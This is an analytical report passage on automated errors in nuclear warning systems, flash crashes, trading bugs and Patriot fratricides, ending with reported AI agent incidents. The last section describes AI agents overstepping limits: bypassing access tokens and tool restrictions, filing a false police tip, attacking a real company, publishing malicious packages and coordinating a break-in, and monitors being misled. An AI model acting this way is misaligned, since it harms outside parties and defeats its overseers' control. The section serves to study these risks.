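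The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the same false alarms could have had worse results if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment or if tensions had been higher. He also thought that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape were overlooking flaws in the system's design. The second big American alarm came only seven months after the first, and Forden concludes that complex organisations keep failing in new ways. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make a similar point about the Cold War's proxy wars. None escalated into a direct war between great powers, but they attribute this to management that was "sometimes barely successful", often with hours to decide.

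An alert can also alarm the other side. After the November 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their systems and go on alert themselves. An American official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." Such an exchange of alerts would be the same feedback that ends peace in the models of mutual fear, though none is known to have followed these alarms.

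The years without war are modest evidence for the reassuring view. Suppose someone initially thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. Fifty years without war would raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 to 71 percent and reduce the average estimate from 1 percent to 0.6 percent a year.

In both American cases, the safeguard was part of the system's design. People received data from independent sensors and had time to examine them. Luck probably mattered more in 1983, when Petrov had only one type of sensor to rely on and the fault happened to show only five missiles. But even if he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would still have had to believe the alarm and choose to retaliate.

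The fastest responses in 1980 were those that officers could reverse. SAC's duty controller sent crews to their aircraft before anyone had checked the warning, and the false alarm wasted only some fuel and sleep. An automated agent could safely follow a similar rule for reversible steps, but letting the same unconfirmed message start an attack would be much more dangerous.

### Pledges to keep people in control

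Governments have begun to promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision, the first such statement China had made jointly with the United States. The American defence act passed the following month included a similar policy. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, though some nuclear-armed states opposed it.

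The Biden–Xi statement is a political commitment with no means of verification. Russia, the one country known to have built a semi-automatic retaliation system, did not join it or the 2022 pledge. A state could also comply with the statement and still rely on software for everything its leader sees before deciding. The 2022 wording is stronger here because it covers the information the leader receives as well as the order.

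In all four of the best-known alarms, people controlled the launch decision, and the errors were in the warnings they received. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which operators defer to a system over their own judgement, and note that manipulated data can make a neural network misidentify its input with high confidence. If the same network interpreted both satellite and radar data, one such error could make the two sensors appear to agree. An officer who saw only the network's conclusion would lack the kind of raw data that showed the 1979 and 1980 alarms were false.

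## Flash crashes and runaway trading algorithms

In the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had a few minutes to compare their screens with the raw data. Trading programs can do serious damage in less time. They also leave unusually good records. Exchanges log every trade, so investigators can often work out what each program did and when.

### 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the two federal market regulators, released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their joint report, which describes the trading almost second by second, starting with the E-mini,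 a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Waiting orders to buy E-minis have shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion that morning |
| 2:32 | A mutual-fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought, and the price falls by about 3% |
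| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders exchange over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their normal prices |

Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. The company had made a sale of this size before, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with 20 minutes this time.

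The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long. These firms accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then began to sell. Their trading raised the volume, which made the mutual-fund company's program sell faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

A calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells adds m contracts to the total volume as intermediaries pass it along. The program then settles at a rate of s contracts a minute, where s = 0.09 × (10,000 + ms), so s = 900/(1 − 0.09m).

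| Volume created by each contract sold (m) | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | rises without limit |

The real program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause. Its designers had used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, which it probably is on most days. On 6 May, much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. This was closer to a perception error than to a malfunction, since the program measured the volume correctly but the volume no longer indicated how much the market could absorb.

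A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that stopped automatically after large price moves so that people could check what was happening. Those people worried about faulty data, their own losses and a disaster they might not have heard about yet. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel trades. If a firm bought shares cheaply and resold them, and an exchange then cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe shares it did not have.

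Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", absurd bids that firms post only because the rules require them to always quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes before. The exchanges and the industry regulator FINRA cancelled all these trades that evening.

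### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, made by more than 15,000 accounts. Using only the three days before the crash, they identified accounts that traded often but held little. They classified the 16 busiest of these as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers.

The High Frequency Traders followed the same pattern during the crash as before it. Second by second, they tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. Market Makers usually did the opposite, which cushions price moves, but their pattern changed on 6 May. Even so, they held what they had bought until after the pause, whereas the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before it, as the price fell sharply.

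High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and Market Makers never more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed the 75,000 that one company wanted to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim to show what caused the price changes, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their results are evidence against the idea that the fast programs malfunctioned or suddenly changed strategy. But behaviour that is harmless on ordinary days can still make a crash worse, and testing each program on ordinary days would not have revealed the danger.

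The role of the large sale is more contested. The joint report treats it as the trigger. The data firm Nanex argued that the seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately and only waited for others to buy. In a 2016 study of the program's trades, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index had broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from supporting prices in the other.

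The joint report's figures support a middle position. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of 30,000. The program made about 35,000 of those sales, so there would have been no gap without it if everyone else had acted the same. But it sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. A sale of this size was evidently not enough to cause a crash once buyers had returned. Just before the pause, though, almost any seller could have moved the price. Duffy (2010), Senate testimony for CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, reports that the last fall before the pause was 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts by several traders.

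### Knight Capital's old code

In the 2010 flash crash, each program broadly worked as designed. The losses at Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012 came from an execution error, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces back almost a decade.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the software and never retested Power Peg, which would no longer stop after filling an order.

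In July 2012 Knight Capital installed new trading code that reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which did not register that orders had been filled and so kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unintended long positions of $3.5 billion and short positions of $3.15 billion, and it lost over $460 million.

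Knight had several chances to prevent this. Another part of its software recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass the information to the router. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. Knight's unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, so enforcing it depended on somebody watching a screen, and the screen did not show the limit.

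One attempted repair made things worse. Engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven working servers, which still contained the old Power Peg code. More incoming orders then triggered the old code on those servers too. Before the repair, comparing the servers would have shown that one behaved differently from the other seven, but afterward all eight had the same fault.

Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when test data from a weekend exercise continued to generate live price quotes on Monday morning. NORAD's false alarm of 1979 had begun in much the same way. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million and changed the system involved, but the SEC found that the company never asked whether its controls could stop erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them.

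### Newer mistakes

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the alert that followed listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings could not be overridden, but the trader was able to dismiss the rest without reading them all. No limit applied to the total value of an order, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had one.

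According to the Financial Conduct Authority, the software blocked $255 billion of the order and sent $189 billion to a trading algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator, puts the amount sent at $196 billion. One monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team was away, and its stand-ins did not react to 284 more alerts. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Fortune (2024) reports that the bank lost $48 million and that major European indices briefly fell by more than 4 percent.

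The outcome could have been much worse. The algorithm sold less than 1 percent of what it received before the trader cancelled, partly because it was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day. That gave the trader time to correct the mistake after every warning had failed. Waddell & Reed's program did not spread its sales this way.

Cryptocurrency markets have a form of feedback closer to that of the 2010 flash crash. Many traders there borrow to make larger bets, and an exchange's software automatically closes a bet once losses use up the trader's deposit. The forced sale lowers the price, which can trigger more closures even when the software follows its rules. On 10 October 2025, President Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and exchanges closed more than $19 billion of these bets within about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

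### Do pauses work?

The five-second pause in 2010 came from a safeguard that stops trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the price too far. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction at 1,056.75 points and rose more than 40 points in three minutes. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing buyers back and leading to the recovery.

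The timing makes this plausible, but we can't tell from a single crash what would have happened without a pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well, but thought five seconds might be too short after major news. Traders in 2010 mostly needed to find out that nothing new had happened, whereas after a real shock they would need time to work out what the news meant.

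The pause also covered only one market. Individual shares hit their worst prices after it, while the E-mini was already recovering. Regulators responded by adding circuit breakers that automatically halt trading in an individual stock after a large price move.

An expected trading halt may speed up the selling it is meant to stop. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders who fear being locked in may sell early, which makes the halt more likely. Suppose selling now costs a trader 1 percent and being caught by a halt costs 5 percent. Selling now is better once the chance of a halt exceeds one in five, and each early sale raises that chance for everyone else. The standoff game has the same structure, with the other side's strike in place of the halt.

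China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A fall of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. The two limits were so close together that anyone still hoping to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. Bad economic news could also explain the selling, so the circuit breaker may not have caused it.

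In a standoff between automated agents, a pause that begins at a known level of fighting could create a similar rush. An agent that expected the next strike to trigger the pause would have an incentive to make that strike itself. The agents would have less reason to hurry if neither could predict the exact trigger, or if the pause also protected the side that had held back.

### Could there be a flash war?

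Several writers on military AI treat the 2010 crash as a preview of a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to one another faster than people can intervene. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues in detail that a program built to win battles may escalate in steps that each make sense but together lead to a war nobody wanted, much as selling in a falling market makes sense for each seller. It calls high-frequency trading algorithms the "primary drivers" of the crash, a stronger claim than either the joint report or Kirilenko and colleagues make.

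CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that such claims are untested and rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. It also argues that better information may calm a crisis, and that a model trained on history would rarely predict war because wars are rare. In 2023 CSIS ran crisis games in which 29 national security professionals faced a nuclear rival with scripted moves. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that those capabilities were uncertain. The two groups' first responses to the crisis did not differ significantly.

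That result is weak evidence about flash wars. The experiment tested whether people choose differently when they know more about a rival's AI, with no automated agents on either side, and 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The argument from rarity is better, but it applies only to programs that estimate the chance of war from past cases, which excludes programs like Power Peg that make no estimates.

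The trading cases share some features with a standoff between machines. The programs acted faster than people could follow, responded to each other's actions and often relied on the same signals. Some also had hidden thresholds; the mutual-fund company, for example, could not know at what price other firms' programs would shut down. Such thresholds can cause inadvertent escalation, the subject of Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021).

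The crashes are evidence about how errors spread between fast programs. They cannot show whether a threat of retaliation would still deter if such errors occurred, because no program in these markets threatened to punish another for selling, as a pricing algorithm might punish a price cut.

Market crashes also limit themselves, because falling prices eventually make shares a bargain and buyers return. A strike gives the other side no similar reason to stop the escalation, and may well provoke another strike.

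Stopping also has a different effect in a standoff than in a market. In the 2010 crash, firms whose programs shut themselves down made the fall worse, because a market needs someone to keep buying. In the standoff game, a program that stops is holding. Doing nothing when in doubt is therefore a better default for a weapon than for a market maker, although a side that also stopped its defences would invite an attack.

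Markets have an authority above the traders, while two hostile states have none above them. An exchange can halt all traders at once, and it can refuse to change its rules for programs that cope badly with them. *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the head of India's National Stock Exchange blamed trading algorithms for turmoil in its closing auction and said that traders should retrain them instead of asking the regulator to change the auction.

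Exchanges can also cancel trades, but they do not always do so. According to CoinLab's *Kraken* (2026), bitcoin briefly traded at C$24,250 on the exchange Kraken's Canadian-dollar market on 21 November 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Kraken to Honor BTC/CAD Trades After 70% Price Dislocation* that this was about 70 percent below the price elsewhere and that the exchange let the trades stand. This hurt the sellers, but buyers who know that trades will stand have less reason to withdraw in a crash. Blackouts and missile strikes offer no such choice, because no authority can cancel them.

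### Safeguards that need no exchange

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concedes that combat has no central authority to trigger a circuit breaker. It proposes that states agree on a measure of escalation, such as one based on the number of combatants and the types of weapons in use, and build a breaker into every military AI system by treaty. When the breaker tripped, attacks would pause but surveillance would continue. The Center acknowledges that an aggressor might stay just below the trigger, or reach its goals before the pause. Each side would also have to trust the other's breaker to work, because a state that stopped while its opponent's software carried on would suffer the full damage of an attack.

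The lessons from Knight and Citigroup are easier to apply because one side can act on them alone. A limit should stop the system automatically and run outside the program it restrains. Staff should know when to disconnect a faulty system before they try to repair it. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, and the Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that following an order through all of them could have exposed the gaps. Testing the whole chain from a sensor through an analysis program to a weapon could likewise expose gaps.

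A limit on speed or size can weaken a threat, which is a problem trading firms do not face. If the designers of the two grid agents capped each agent's retaliation at half the damage it could otherwise do, the expected retaliation would fall from 60 to 30 and c would fall from 50 to 20. With d still at 20, the tolerated error rate would drop from 71 to 50 percent. If the cap also halved the gains and damage from first strikes, every payoff in the game would halve. The tolerated error rate would then stay at 71 percent, and a mistaken strike would do half as much harm. Capping both first strikes and retaliation is therefore better, but it works only if both sides adopt the cap and neither can secretly remove it.

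## Errors of automated weapons and AI agents in use

Air-defence systems, unlike trading programs, have to identify attacks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries misidentified two friendly aircraft as incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

### Two aircraft mistaken for missiles

The Patriot batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, which was meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are far more friendly aircraft that it could hit by mistake.

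On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists what had already gone wrong. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough for a descending jet to meet them. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault its crew didn't know about. A second, unencrypted check might have worked, but the Patriot battery did not have the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had little idea what else was in the air.

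The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

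Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, according to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile destroyed an American F/A-18.

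The official Central Command summary, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. It says operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Hawley thinks that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor found the jet while searching for a missile. The two accounts of the cause are harder to reconcile than those of the order, which may be compatible because Hawley accepts that calling the launchers to ready amounted to an order to fire.

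According to Central Command, the matching reports made everyone more confident. But the command centre had labelled the track a missile after hearing from the first battery, so its agreement was not independent evidence. If Hawley is right about the order, a perception error at several posts led to an execution error at one of them.

### Why such a rare error still killed people

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, and concluded that even a very unlikely failure could be expected to cause accidents. The error rate can look tiny or alarming depending on the denominator used.

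| Two mistaken shootings as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| Engagements by American Patriot units | 2 in 11 |
| Coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations, if every unit saw every flight once | about 1 in 1.2 million |

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the share of engagements. The share is so high because Patriot engaged only nine real missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, fewer than one engagement in 400 would have hit a friendly aircraft. Patriot's automatic mode was much better suited to a war with that many missiles than to the one in which it was used.

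Two events are also too few to give a precise rate. The 95 percent interval runs from one shooting in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700. If interference created the second track, the rate should not be calculated per flight, because the number of false tracks would depend on how long the radars were running.

These mistakes were serious, and the Army's own tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify objects it detected. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. This is some evidence against the argument behind Myerson's proper equilibrium, that people take more care to prevent worse mistakes.

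After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. An automated retaliation system could lose its deterrent value in the same way if its owner stopped trusting it and switched it off.

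Misidentification remains a problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that officials judged the shootdown preventable, despite the constant threat of missile and drone attacks.

### AI agents on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models, acting as agents, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

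One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records showed the tip marked as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The victim of a cyberattack would probably notice sooner, but establishing that the attack had been a mistake could take just as long.

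These cases do not give an error rate, because Anthropic did not publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

It published more about four worse incidents, in which Claude models were doing hacking exercises. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, an error much like retaliating against the wrong country. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the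 model used to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated when they were real. After further tests, Anthropic changed its initial view that this was an ordinary perception error. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

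The models of false alarms earlier in this report treat the error rate as a property of the sensor. Mythos 5's error also depended on what it was trying to do. An agent ordered to find and punish attackers might likewise mistake ambiguous data for evidence of an attack, even if it would read the same data correctly in another role. Tests of its judgement in other roles would not reveal this problem.

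In the same experiment, Mythos 5's errors did not become much rarer as the apparent risk of harm rose, though this was only one situation. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

### How much the rates vary

Anthropic and others have measured rates of unintended action in several tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, gives the figures for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the result of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

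| Model | Conditions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | UK hacking test, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off | unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated hacking test that it could solve only by going out of bounds | severely harmful action in about 80% of runs |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | The same simulated test | about 30% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding test in which testers wrote the start of the model's response | destructive action in 40–48% of cases |
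| Mythos Preview | The same coding test | 18–25% |
| Mythos Preview | Automated monitoring of its responses | evasion of a restriction in under 0.01% of responses |

In the two simulated tests, rates differ between model versions by a factor of roughly two or three. Mythos Preview's rates in the last two rows differ by a factor of at least 1,800. Those rows count different behaviours, but the conditions probably explain much of the gap. Testers look for situations where a model is likely to fail, whereas most ordinary use gives it no reason to break a rule.

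Newer models are not always safer. Mythos 5 did worse than Anthropic's other models on tests of the behaviours seen in the incidents, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause. An operator would therefore have to measure the error rate again after every update.

A count of real incidents can produce very different rates, depending on which transcripts are included. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found seven such runs in total, or one in 69 million. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so the second rate is weak evidence of what it would do if it had an opportunity.

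### Errors that pass from one agent to another

Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone, but an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved multiple agents. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that many of them had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Errors can therefore spread from one agent to another as well as coincide.

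Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack by mistake, and every agent that attacks persuades an average of 0.9 others to join. Each initial error then leads to ten attacking agents on average, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the average number persuaded is above 1, an attack can keep growing until there are no agents left to persuade. Testing agents one at a time would measure the error rate of one in 1,000 but not how attacks spread between agents.

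A supervisor can also adopt the errors of the system it supervises. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The Patriot command centre similarly relied on a battery's mistaken report. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, so the problem can be reduced.

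### From errors per decision to errors per hour

A low error rate per decision can still mean frequent errors if an agent decides quickly. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a second, with one error per million decisions, makes an error about every 17 minutes.

| Errors per decision | One decision a minute | One a second | 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | every 7 days | every 2.8 hours | every 10 seconds |
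| 1 in a million | every 1.9 years | every 12 days | every 17 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | every 1,900 years | every 32 years | every 12 days |

An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a second needs an error rate below one in 1.6 trillion to average no more than one mistake in 50 years. This assumes that errors are independent. Real errors would come in clusters with longer gaps between them, because an agent that checks the same misleading radar track a thousand times will probably misread it every time.

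The tolerated error rate in the standoff game is a probability per encounter, so comparing it with an error rate per decision requires a conversion. Since neither agent sees the other's move before choosing, a reasonable length for one encounter is the time an agent needs to detect a strike. Suppose the other side makes 1,000 decisions a second and strikes by mistake once per million decisions. If detection takes one second, the chance of a mistaken strike is 0.1 percent, which even the dangerous standoff with c = 2 and d = 80 can tolerate. If detection takes more than about 25 seconds, the chance exceeds that standoff's limit of 2.4 percent. For the grid agents, whose limit is 71 percent, detection could take about 21 minutes.

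Faster detection therefore reduces the incentive to strike first, but mistaken strikes would still occur about every 17 minutes.

### Why these are not rates of mistaken retaliation

The rate of mistaken retaliation is the rate of false alarms times the chance that the agent strikes after each one. None of these records includes both numbers for an agent deterring an opponent. The Patriot record comes closest, since its crews fired at what they took for attacks. But they were trying to stop a missile in flight, which requires a quicker and less certain decision than punishing whoever launched it. The aircraft they fired at were also friendly, so no enemy had to decide whether to retaliate.

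The AI agents in the hacking exercises were told to attack permitted targets, and they went beyond them. They weren't responding to an attack, and nobody had threatened them with retaliation. Their rates measure how often an agent oversteps when its task rewards overstepping.

A direct test would give an agent the means to retaliate, let it run through long quiet periods, and count how often it struck after realistic false alarms. To show with 95 percent confidence that it strikes less than once per million false alarms, testers would need about three million independent alarms without a strike. They would also have to convince the agent that the alarms were real. In Anthropic's simulated test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real one.
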